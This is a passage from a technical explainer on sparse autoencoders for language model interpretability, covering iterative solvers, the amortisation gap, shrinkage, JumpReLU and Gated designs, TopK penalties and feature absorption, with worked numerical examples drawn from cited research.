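If $z$ starts at zero, the first iteration is the same calculation, up to scale, as a ReLU encoder whose rows equal the decoder vectors and whose biases are all $-\lambda$. A sparse autoencoder has no equivalent of the later iterations, which score each latent against $x - Dz$, the part of the activation that the current code does not reconstruct. An active latent therefore lowers the scores of similar ones. A latent can switch off in one iteration and switch back on in a later one. The problem is convex, so the iterations converge to the lowest possible loss.

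Matching pursuit is a simpler method that builds the code one latent at a time:

1. Start with an empty code and set the residual $r$ to $x$.
2. Compute the dot product of $r$ with every decoder vector and choose the latent with the largest.
3. Give that latent a value equal to its dot product.
4. Subtract the latent's contribution from $r$, and return to step 2 until enough latents are active.

In the example, matching pursuit first chooses latent 2 with a value of 1.10. This leaves a residual of (−0.056, 0.192), on which the three latents score −0.056, 0 and 0.192. Latent 1 no longer looks useful, so matching pursuit chooses latent 3 next.

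| Method | Active latents and values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | $d_1$: 1.00, $d_2$: 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Matching pursuit | $d_2$: 1.10, $d_3$: 0.19 | 0.003 |
| FISTA, as $\lambda$ approaches zero | $d_2$: 1.04, $d_3$: 0.21 | 0 |
| True code | $d_1$: 1.00, $d_3$: 0.50 | 0 |

Both solvers reconstruct $x$ far better than TopK, but neither finds the true support. Matching pursuit selects a wrong latent at its first step and cannot remove it later. FISTA misses the true support because latents 2 and 3 also reproduce $x$ exactly and have a lower L1 penalty, with values that add up to 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the true code. The true pair cannot be identified from $x$ alone, because three such vectors in two dimensions allow more than one exact solution.

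The best sparse code and the true code can therefore differ, even with a perfect dictionary. The *amortisation gap* is the loss in quality from computing the code in one fixed encoder pass instead of solving for the best code for each input. The name refers to doing the work of solving once, during training, and reusing the result for every later input.

### Why a single pass cannot always be exact

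O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this gap cannot be zero, even when the true code is recoverable. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- There are $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, with $K \log(N/K) \le M < N$, and the projection keeps different sparse codes distinguishable. Compressed sensing theory then says that a solver can recover the code.
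- Any code with up to $K$ nonzero entries can occur, where $K$ is at least 2.
- The encoder is one linear map followed by a nonlinearity, which is ReLU in the proof.
- Recovery must be exact for every code, apart from signs.

The proof starts with inputs that contain a single feature. For each one, the matching latent must have the right value, and all other pre-activations must be zero or negative so that ReLU removes them. When an input contains both features 1 and 2, its pre-activations are the sums of those for the two separate inputs, because the map is linear. Latent 1 already gets the right value from feature 1, so feature 2 must add exactly zero to it. A negative contribution, which ReLU would remove if feature 2 appeared alone, would make latent 1's value too low when both features are present.

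The same holds for every pair, so each latent must respond to its own feature and give exactly zero for all others. This is impossible because it requires $N$ independent directions and the activation has only $M$.

The earlier example of three vectors 120 degrees apart is a small case of this. When two features are on, the right latents fire, but at half strength. The theorem concerns the whole code, including the values, so an encoder that gets the values wrong may still choose the correct support. The theorem is therefore compatible with Makhzani and Frey's proof that TopK finds the correct support when the dictionary vectors overlap little enough.

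The theorem is compatible with earlier results showing that shallow autoencoders can recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues cite two such results, one by Rangamani and colleagues and one by Nguyen and colleagues. In both, recovery succeeds with high probability if the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary and the codes come from a particular random distribution. An encoder can succeed on most inputs of that kind and still fail on some of the codes that the theorem covers. The theorem doesn't establish how common those failures are or how much they matter.

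### How large the gap is in practice

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues used synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active on each input. They scored the codes by mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs latents with true features and averages the absolute correlation within the pairs. A score of 1 means each latent tracks its feature perfectly, up to scale. They compared the standard encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has a hidden layer, and with iterative solvers.

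When the encoders were trained directly on the true codes, the largest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder, and the gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the encoders were instead trained to reconstruct the input using the true dictionary, the MLP scored nearly 10% higher, and an iterative solver that started from the standard encoder's code scored highest. The dictionary could not have caused the difference in either test, so the difference comes from the encoder.

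The results changed when the methods also had to learn the dictionary. Sparse coding, which solves for the codes throughout training, scored over 10% higher than the rest. But running a solver on the finished dictionary of a sparse autoencoder gave about the same score as the autoencoder's own encoder.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained a standard encoder, an MLP encoder and an iterative method on GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents. The MLP had a slightly lower normalised reconstruction error than the standard encoder (0.055 compared with 0.061) and used fewer latents per token (31 compared with 36). They used GPT-4o to explain 500 latents from each method and tested whether a second copy of GPT-4o could predict from the explanation where the latent fires. The median score was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for each of the other two methods.

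Bricken and colleagues worried that a strong encoder might find features that the language model cannot access. The MLP's latents were easier to explain, but that does not show that GPT-2 uses them. O'Neill and colleagues say they cannot yet account for the MLP's advantage and that poor training probably held back the iterative method. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU encoders.

### Replacing the encoder but keeping the dictionary

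A low score can come from a poor encoder, a poor dictionary or both. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by training sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with ten active features per input, then freezing their dictionaries and replacing the encoders with FISTA. It also tested the methods on combinations of features that never occurred together in training.

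For most types of autoencoder, replacing the encoder with FISTA made little difference. The MCC was between about 0.15 and 0.4 either way. DL-FISTA, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating its own dictionary, scored about 0.75 to 0.95, and FISTA with the true dictionary was close to perfect. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the learned dictionary is the main bottleneck, because a solver cannot make up for dictionary vectors that point in the wrong directions.

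The encoder still had some effect. The main comparison used a FISTA penalty weight of 0.1, but the best weight for most frozen dictionaries was about 0.5. At that weight, with 5,000 features, replacing the encoder with FISTA raised the score of the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders from roughly 0.25 to 0.4. FISTA reached about 0.95 with the true dictionary, so replacing the encoder closed around a fifth of the gap.

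TopK was an exception with only 100 features, because its dictionary was good and its encoder was the weaker part. The decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA on this dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations. But only 49% of the latents the encoder activated were correct, and the encoder's codes scored no more than about 0.45 in a separate test of the same size.

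It is unclear whether that holds for larger dictionaries, because the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, TopK loses its advantage with 5,000 features, where cosine similarities fall to between 0.2 and 0.35, but according to a figure caption, TopK stays above 0.9 at every size.

The supports were almost entirely wrong with 5,000 features:

| Encoder | Latents active (10 features present) | Share that were correct |
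|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 120 | 0.9% |
| JumpReLU | About 300 | 0.5% |
| TopK | About 10 | 3% |

These shares depend on the decoder as well as the encoder. The researchers decided which latent was correct for a feature by matching decoder vectors to true directions, so if no vector points in the feature's direction, no choice of latents can be correct.

DL-FISTA also failed at this size. Its dictionary vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true directions, and with 10,000 features its MCC fell to about 0.3. Too little data may be part of the reason. These experiments used 5,000 training inputs, so with 5,000 features, each feature was active on only about ten inputs. With 100 features, DL-FISTA improved from about 0.5 to 0.98 when the number of inputs rose from 100 to 1,000. The sparse autoencoders gained little or got worse even with 100,000 inputs, but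 the researchers did not test this with a large dictionary.

Replacing the encoder with FISTA after training shows that a better solver cannot fix most finished dictionaries, but it doesn't show how much the encoder contributed to their errors. Only active latents learn from an input, so a poor encoder can cause a poor dictionary before FISTA takes over. DL-FISTA's strong results on small problems fit this explanation, since it used a solver during training as well.

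### Why a larger encoder may not be enough

The MLP results suggest that giving the encoder more capacity could close the gap. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried this in a small example with three features in two dimensions. The training data contained features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3 together.

With an extra layer of 256 units, the encoder recovered the combinations from training almost perfectly. On inputs that contained features 1 and 3, it was completely wrong and returned one of the training combinations instead. An iterative solver with a good dictionary avoids this mistake because it uses only the input and the dictionary, regardless of which features appeared together in training.

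The same test is hard to run on a language model because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead trained simple classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, average accuracy was 95.8% for DL-FISTA, 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. On Pythia-70M, it was 92.4% for DL-FISTA and 92.2% for both the TopK autoencoder and the raw activations. DL-FISTA learned its own dictionary as well as its own codes, so we cannot attribute these small gains to the solver alone.

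Solving for every input is also slow. FISTA typically takes 100 to 300 iterations, while LISTA, a network whose layers imitate those iterations with learned weights, needs only 10 to 20. In the synthetic experiments, DL-FISTA took about as long as a sparse autoencoder for dictionaries of up to 1,000 latents, but took up to 6,000 seconds for larger ones.

### An autoencoder based on matching pursuit

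A compromise is to build a short solver into the encoder and train the dictionary through it. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) did this with matching pursuit in *From Flat to Hierarchical* and called the result MP-SAE. Its encoder first subtracts the learned baseline $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation, then runs the matching pursuit steps above. It has no separate encoder matrix because it computes the scores with the decoder vectors. Training passes gradients back through all the steps, so the dictionary adapts to this way of choosing latents.

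With unit-length decoder vectors, each step reduces the squared error by exactly the square of the new latent's value:

$$\|r^{(t)}\|^2 = \|r^{(t-1)}\|^2 - z_t^2 .$$

In the earlier example, the error falls from 1.25 to 0.04 after the first step, a drop of $1.10^2$. An extra step therefore never makes the reconstruction worse, and a user can change the number of active latents after training. TopK has no such guarantee, and on activations from the image model DINOv2, its error sometimes increased when $k$ exceeded the value used in training.

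The main synthetic test used data with 20 features arranged in hierarchies. Eleven were parents, three of which had three children each. A child could be active only with its parent, and never with a sibling. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders mixed the parents' directions into the children's latents, a form of absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders sometimes avoided this, but made sibling directions point partly away from each other when they should have been perpendicular.

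MP-SAE recovered the dictionary exactly when siblings were perpendicular, and still did well when their cosine similarity was 0.3. It suits this parent-child structure because subtracting the parent's contribution leaves the child's direction in the residual. When the similarity between siblings was 0.9, MP-SAE still separated parents from children but no longer reproduced that similarity.

This test left out superposition, an important difficulty in language models, because its 20 features lay in a space of 20 dimensions. The other autoencoders had to match the true average of 1.36 active latents per input, whereas MP-SAE could keep adding latents until the residual was small.

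On four image and vision-language models, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders at similar sparsity. Its dictionary vectors overlapped more than theirs, but the ones it selected for the same input overlapped less. This is expected, since a vector similar to one already chosen can explain little of what remains.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on images of handwritten digits, found that the first latents chosen often resembled whole digits, and later ones added individual pen strokes. With 1,000 latents and ten steps, MP-SAE reconstructed the digits better than the four one-pass designs, with about half as many parameters. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports only preliminary experiments on language models.

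The encoder is also slower than an ordinary one because each step needs the residual from the step before. An input with 80 active latents requires 80 sequential rounds of scoring instead of one. The method also does not correct its earlier choices. In the example, latent 2 keeps its value of 1.10 after latent 3 is added, although 1.04 would then be better. Orthogonal matching pursuit, an older variant, recalculates all the values after each choice and would reach an exact reconstruction here, but it would still keep latent 2.

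## How the sparsity penalty decides which latents survive and how strongly

The trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity can be solved exactly for a single latent. Suppose an activation contains a single feature of strength $a$, and the latent's unit-length decoder vector points exactly in the feature's direction. If the latent has value $z$, the squared error is $(a-z)^2$. The best $z$ depends on the sparsity penalty.

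With an L1 penalty, the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$. Its slope is $-2(a-z) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. Since $z$ can't be negative, the solution is

$$z = \max(a - \lambda/2,\; 0).$$

This is soft-thresholding. An L0 penalty instead adds a fixed cost $\lambda$ whenever the latent is active, so the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda \cdot 1[z>0]$. An active latent should then have the value $a$, which leaves no error and costs $\lambda$. A silent one costs $a^2$. The solution is

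$$z = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a^2 > \lambda, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cutoff is 0.2 under L1 and $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$ under L0. A feature of strength 1.0 survives at 0.8 under L1 and at 1.0 under L0. A feature of strength 0.5 survives at 0.3 under L1 and is set to zero under L0. Lowering the L0 cutoff to 0.2 would require $\lambda = 0.04$.

TopK has no fixed cutoff because it selects latents only by rank. If an input contains both features, in perpendicular directions, TopK with $k=1$ keeps the stronger one. It would still keep that one if both were ten times weaker, whereas either penalty would then set both activations to zero.

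Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive all three rules from sparse coding with non-negative values. The first step of a solver like FISTA is a soft threshold under an L1 penalty, JumpReLU under an L0 penalty, and TopK when a hard limit of $k$ active latents replaces the penalty. Their own method allows negative values and keeps the $k$ largest in absolute size, so one latent can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They report better reconstruction than TopK and JumpReLU on four language models.

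A toy experiment shows how the non-negativity condition can keep a latent from firing for a feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained TopK autoencoders on a small synthetic model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Two pairs of features lay in almost exactly opposite directions. The best autoencoder learned one latent for each pair, and that latent fired for only one of the two features, even though its direction also matched the other almost perfectly apart from its sign.

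### Shrinkage

In the one-latent case, L1 lowers every surviving value by $\lambda/2$, so the feature of strength 1.0 loses 20% and the feature of strength 0.5 loses 40%. This reduction, called shrinkage, happens because the penalty depends on a value's size as well as on whether it is zero.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) cites a version of the formula by Wright and Sharkey. The learned value is $g - cd/2$, where $g$ is the true value, $c$ is the L1 coefficient and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the activation. The factor $d$ appears when the loss averages the squared error over the dimensions instead of summing it. The same coefficient then causes more shrinkage in a model with wider activations.

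Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure shrinkage by asking how far the reconstructions are from the best overall scale:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]} .$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 means no bias. In the one-latent example, $\gamma$ is $0.8^2/0.8 = 0.8$. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had a $\gamma$ below 1 on both a one-layer language model and Pythia-2.8B. On the one-layer model, the bias grew as the penalty increased.

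Another test keeps the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then finds the latent values that minimise the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that this tended to raise the values in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK ones. Bal repeated the test on the synthetic model, with about four active latents per input. The L1 values rose by 22.5% on average, and the squared error fell by 91.2%. The TopK values fell by only 0.05% on average, but their squared error still fell by 64.8%, so TopK values can be wrong without being systematically too low.

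Wright and Sharkey's remedy was to fine-tune the autoencoder without the penalty, according to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* used a similar remedy. It kept the encoder fixed to preserve sparsity and trained only the decoder and a scale factor for each latent on reconstruction error.

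### Separating the decision to fire from the strength

Only the decision to fire needs a sparsity penalty, so the Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes separate numbers for the decision and the strength:

$$\pi_i^{\text{gate}} = w_i\cdot(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{gate}}, \qquad \pi_i^{\text{mag}} = e^{r_i}\, w_i\cdot(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{mag}} .$$

The latent fires if $\pi_i^{\text{gate}}$ is positive, and its value is then $\max(\pi_i^{\text{mag}}, 0)$. Both numbers come from the same encoder row $w_i$, so the design adds only two parameters per latent, a scale $r_i$ and a second bias.

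The gate is a step function, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. The training loss adds a term to solve this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max(\pi_i^{\text{gate}}, 0) + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{gate}}\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\text{gate}}$ is reconstructed from the positive gate values using a frozen copy of the decoder. The last term trains the gate to detect features that help reconstruction. Because the copy is frozen, the shrunken gate values can't alter the dictionary directly.

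In the one-latent case with $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 0.5 has a gate value of 0.3. That is enough to open the gate, and the latent can then fire at 0.5. The Gated autoencoder has the cutoff of the L1 penalty without its shrinkage:

| Feature strength | L1 | Gated | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated autoencoders on language models up to the size of Gemma-7B and found a $\gamma$ close to 1 where they measured it. At many sites, Gated autoencoders needed half as many active latents as L1 autoencoders to preserve the same share of the model's performance. The L1 autoencoders had 50% more latents in this comparison, to offset the extra compute used to train the Gated ones. Human raters found the two kinds of latents about equally interpretable.

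Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. The researchers took a trained L1 autoencoder, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned new scales and biases for the values. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated autoencoder, so they conclude that Gated training finds better directions. In a separate test, letting the gate term update the decoder made results worse, which supports this conclusion.

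However, the same latents in the frozen autoencoder also still fired on each input. L1 autoencoders tend to have many weak activations that raise L0 and contribute little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these activations might close some of the gap.

Lower error doesn't always come with better directions. In Bal's synthetic test with about four active latents, TopK found all 22 well-represented features, while L1 found 77% of them. With eight or nine active latents, TopK's error was almost nine times lower than L1's, but each method found only about a quarter of the features.

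### How JumpReLU learns its thresholds

With its shared encoder rows, a Gated autoencoder is mathematically a JumpReLU autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in *Jumping Ahead*, removed the extra loss term and trained with the L0 penalty itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(\pi_i - \theta_i).$$

Since the loss on one input gives a threshold no gradient, training uses the gradient of the average loss:

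$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x - \hat{x}) \;\big|\; \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i),$$

where $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often the pre-activation lies at the threshold. In $\hat{x}$, a latent exactly at its threshold counts at half its value. The expectation is the error that silencing the latent would add on those inputs, and $\lambda$ is the penalty that it would save. If the saving is larger, training raises the threshold.

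For a single latent, the added error is $\theta^2$. At a threshold of 0.5, silencing the latent adds an error of 0.25 and removes a penalty of 0.4, so the threshold rises. At 0.8, silencing it adds an error of 0.64 and removes the same penalty, so the threshold falls. It settles at $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, the same cutoff as in the direct calculation. If other active latents already reconstruct part of the same direction, silencing this one adds less error, so its threshold settles higher.

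Training estimates this gradient from a batch of $N$ inputs:

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{n:\; |\pi_i^{(n)} - \theta_i| < \varepsilon/2} \Big( 2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x^{(n)} - \hat{x}^{(n)}) - \lambda \Big).$$

The forward pass still uses the exact step, but the backward pass replaces its derivative with a window of width $\varepsilon$, a technique called a straight-through estimator. A very narrow window contains few inputs, which makes the estimate noisy, while a wide one biases it by including inputs too far from the threshold. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, used a width of 1.0 instead of 0.001 and an initial threshold of 1.0, and found that JumpReLU performed well with few dead latents under these settings.

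The L0 penalty gives a gradient only to the thresholds. The encoder rows and decoder columns learn from the reconstruction error alone, as they do under TopK. The penalty still affects the dictionary indirectly, because the thresholds determine which inputs a latent fires on, and a latent learns only from those inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a later recipe that adds a small penalty on the pre-activations of dead latents so that these latents also receive a gradient.

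Researchers can also aim for a chosen L0 by replacing the penalty with

$$\lambda \left(\frac{L_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2 .$$

On Gemma 2 9B, this brought L0 close to the target without much change in the balance between sparsity and fidelity. It is less reliable when the pre-activations are noisy. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise during training with a target L0 of 256. At the two noisiest settings, L0 fell to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds.

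Straight-through training can fail in other settings. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) tried JumpReLU in an adapter that steers a language model through sparse features. The thresholds trained only at learning rates about 1,000 times higher than the other weights could tolerate. With limited tuning, the adapter did no better than one with an L1 penalty.

### What became of the 2024 results

*Jumping Ahead* compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each, trained on 8 billion tokens. The main measure was how much Gemma 2 9B's predictions worsened when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. At equal L0, JumpReLU did about as well as TopK and consistently better than Gated. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called this a mild improvement over existing methods.

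Some of JumpReLU's advantage over Gated autoencoders may come from latents that fire very often. JumpReLU and TopK both had more latents active on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be less interpretable. These latents made up fewer than 0.06% of the dictionary, but each one contributes to many reconstructions. The researchers say that removing them might bring JumpReLU's results closer to those of Gated autoencoders.

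BatchTopK and AbsTopK have since outperformed JumpReLU in some comparisons, but it remains in use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) chose JumpReLU for the Qwen3 language models, citing the slight improvement found in earlier work and the strong performance of Gemma Scope.

### Concentrated and spread-out signals

Both penalties favour a signal that lies along one direction over an equally strong signal spread across many. Suppose a component has length 1 and the penalty weight is 0.4. Leaving the component out adds a squared error of 1. If one latent can represent it fully, either penalty is 0.4, so including it lowers the loss. If it is spread equally over 100 perpendicular directions, each latent needs a value of 0.1. The L1 penalty is then $0.4 \times 100 \times 0.1 = 4$ and the L0 penalty is $0.4 \times 100 = 40$. Both exceed 1, so leaving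 the component out gives a lower loss.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, turn this idea into a set of lemmas and theorems. They model the activation on a piece of reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", that recurs in such text. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between ways of writing the same reasoning. It is drawn from a Gaussian distribution spread evenly over $m$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1.

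Under L1, the cue survives with the value $\max(a - \lambda/2, 0)$, just as in the one-latent case. The expected squared length that remains of the varying part is at most

$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b} .$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps 80% of its strength. If the varying part covers 100 directions, at most 5.4% of its squared length survives, and with 400 directions, less than 0.01% does.

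TopK keeps the cue at full strength whenever it ranks among the $K$ largest values. The probability that it does not is at most $2m\,e^{-ma^2/(2b^2)}$, which is negligible when $a = b$ and $m$ is 100. The share of the varying part's squared length that TopK captures is, on average, at most

$$\frac{K}{m}\,\big(2\log(2m) + 2\big).$$

With $K = 10$, this is about 17% for 1,000 directions and 2% for 10,000. Loss is slower under TopK than under L1, because TopK fills its remaining places with whichever parts of $g$ are largest.

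These results assume that the dictionary already contains every relevant direction, the directions are perpendicular, and the code is the best possible one. They don't describe how training chooses the dictionary. Real variation may also be less evenly spread. If a particular form of reasoning often produces the same combination of directions, training could learn one decoder vector for that combination, which would concentrate the signal. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, and say that information about reasoning may still exist across many latents.

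They looked for latents that fire more on reasoning text than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of these latents became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. For the rest, a language model constructed counterexamples, including paraphrases that preserved the reasoning but stopped the latents from firing. Many of the latents therefore respond to surface cues. That fits the theory, but the experiments did not vary the sparsity penalty, so they don't establish that the penalty is the cause.

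### Adding a penalty before TopK

TopK limits the number of active latents but does not directly restrict the ones it drops. A latent can have a fairly high pre-activation on many unrelated inputs without being penalized, as long as it rarely reaches the top $k$. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, tried two penalties that act on the values before TopK selects among them.

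The off-support penalty adds up the positive values of the latents that TopK rejects. The ratio penalty divides the sum of all the positive values (the L1 norm) by the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). In the earlier example, the positive pre-activations are 3.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on input A, and 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.2 on input B. Both sets add up to 3.8, so an ordinary L1 penalty is the same for both, but the ratio is 1.25 for A and 1.78 for B. The square of the ratio estimates the effective number of active latents, which is about 1.6 for A and 3.2 for B. Doubling every value leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty does not push the whole code towards zero.

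Jacquier and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on embeddings from three image models. Their main measure, the monosemanticity score, is the average similarity between images that activate the same latent, with strong activations counting more. For $k = 64$ on the Open Images dataset, the scores were:

| Image model | TopK | With off-support penalty | With ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
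| CLIP | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.401 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.522 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.195 |

Reconstruction stayed the same or improved slightly in all these cases. The researchers chose the penalty weights based on their effect on the same score, though they used separate validation data. The score also relies on the image model that produced the embeddings to measure similarity. A check against human-assigned image labels supports the result. With the off-support penalty, images that activated the same latent were more likely to share a label in all nine combinations of image model and $k$. These results don't include a comparable test on language models or on data with known features.

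The ratio penalty had a smaller effect on the monosemanticity score but concentrated the code more. When the researchers kept fewer latents than in training, only the ratio penalty gave a lower reconstruction error than plain TopK. A simple classifier also needed fewer latents to reach high accuracy, although its final accuracy was about the same.

Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects for at least one input in the batch. A latent that TopK selects for none of the inputs gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so a penalty would push its values towards zero unopposed. In one CLIP autoencoder, removing this restriction from the off-support penalty raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514.

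Jacquier and colleagues also tried extending the off-support penalty to the selected latents, which makes it an ordinary L1 penalty. Reconstruction then worsened much faster as the penalty's weight increased, and the best monosemanticity score was lower.

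## Why a broad latent falls silent when a specific one fires

The penalties above switch off latents whose features are weak. A latent for a strong feature can also stay at zero if another latent represents that feature at a lower penalty. This can happen when one feature occurs only with another, as the word "short" occurs only with the broader feature "starts with S". An autoencoder can build "starts with S" into its latent for "short" and leave the broad latent at zero on that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

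### Two dictionaries with the same reconstruction

Let $f_1$ be the direction of the broad feature and $f_2$ the direction of the specific one. Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. Since $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$, an input that contains either feature is either $f_1$ alone or $f_1 + f_2$.

A faithful dictionary has the decoder vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$. An absorbed dictionary has $f_1$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the second vector unit length.

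| Input | Faithful code | L1 cost | Absorbed code | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, √2) | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs exactly, so only the penalty differs. Absorption lowers the penalty by about $0.59\lambda$ every time the specific feature occurs. No dictionary of unit-length vectors could lower it further, because the latents' values must total at least √2, the length of $f_1 + f_2$, to reconstruct that sum.

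A one-pass encoder can produce the absorbed code. The broad latent needs the encoder row $f_1 - f_2$, which gives the pre-activations

$$(f_1 - f_2)\cdot f_1 = 1, \qquad (f_1 - f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - 1 = 0 .$$

The specific latent needs the encoder row $\sqrt{2}\,f_2$, which gives 0 on the first input and √2 on the second. The broad latent's decoder vector still equals $f_1$, so checking only its direction won't reveal that the latent is silent when the specific one fires. If ten specific features have their own latents, the broad latent's encoder row can subtract all ten, which creates ten cases where the broad latent doesn't fire.

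Absorption can also develop gradually. Suppose the specific latent's decoder vector points along $f_2 + \delta f_1$, and the broad latent's encoder row is $f_1 - \delta f_2$. With the specific latent's value scaled to match, reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. The L1 cost of an input with both features is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Gradient descent therefore has a downhill path from the faithful dictionary to the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues prove the same thing for decoder vectors of unrestricted length, where the cost falls from 2 to 1. The argument covers only this family of weights. It establishes that the faithful dictionary is not a minimum of the loss, but not where training will end.

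*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links absorption in larger hierarchies to partial minima, points where changing either of two groups of variables alone does not lower the loss. In its example, one latent responds only to Border Collies and another to the remaining dog breeds. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that dictionary learning recovers features stably when switching one feature off does not change the range of values the others can take. A broad feature fails this condition because switching it off forces the specific features under it to zero.

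Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an L1 autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The broad feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When all four occurred independently, each latent learned one feature. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the broad one, the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution for that pair, and the other two latents still learned one feature each.

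Absorption is often incomplete. A latent for $f_1 + f_2$ fixes the ratio between the two features, so it cannot follow a change in the strength of only one. When the researchers varied the broad feature's strength slightly, the broad latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs with both features at full strength, making up the part of the broad feature that the specific latent did not supply. When the broad feature's strength fell to 0.75, the broad latent did not fire. In another test, where the specific feature occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, the broad latent fired at 0.67 when both were present.

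### Why TopK gives the same incentive

TopK has no sparsity penalty to lower, but absorption frees one of its $k$ active latents to represent another feature. Suppose $k = 2$ and an input contains $f_1$, $f_2$ and an unrelated perpendicular feature $f_3$, all at strength 1. With the faithful dictionary, TopK must omit one feature, which adds a squared error of 1. With the absorbed dictionary, one latent covers $f_1 + f_2$, the other covers $f_3$, and the reconstruction is exact.

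Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder with $k = 2$, trained on 12 perpendicular features. The broad feature was present on 40% of inputs, the specific one on 60% of those, and each of the other ten on 15%. An input therefore contained 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the average of two latents per input that $k$ allowed. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. A limit high enough for every input would remove this particular incentive, because turning off the broad latent would no longer make room for a feature that would otherwise be left out.

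### Testing absorption with first letters

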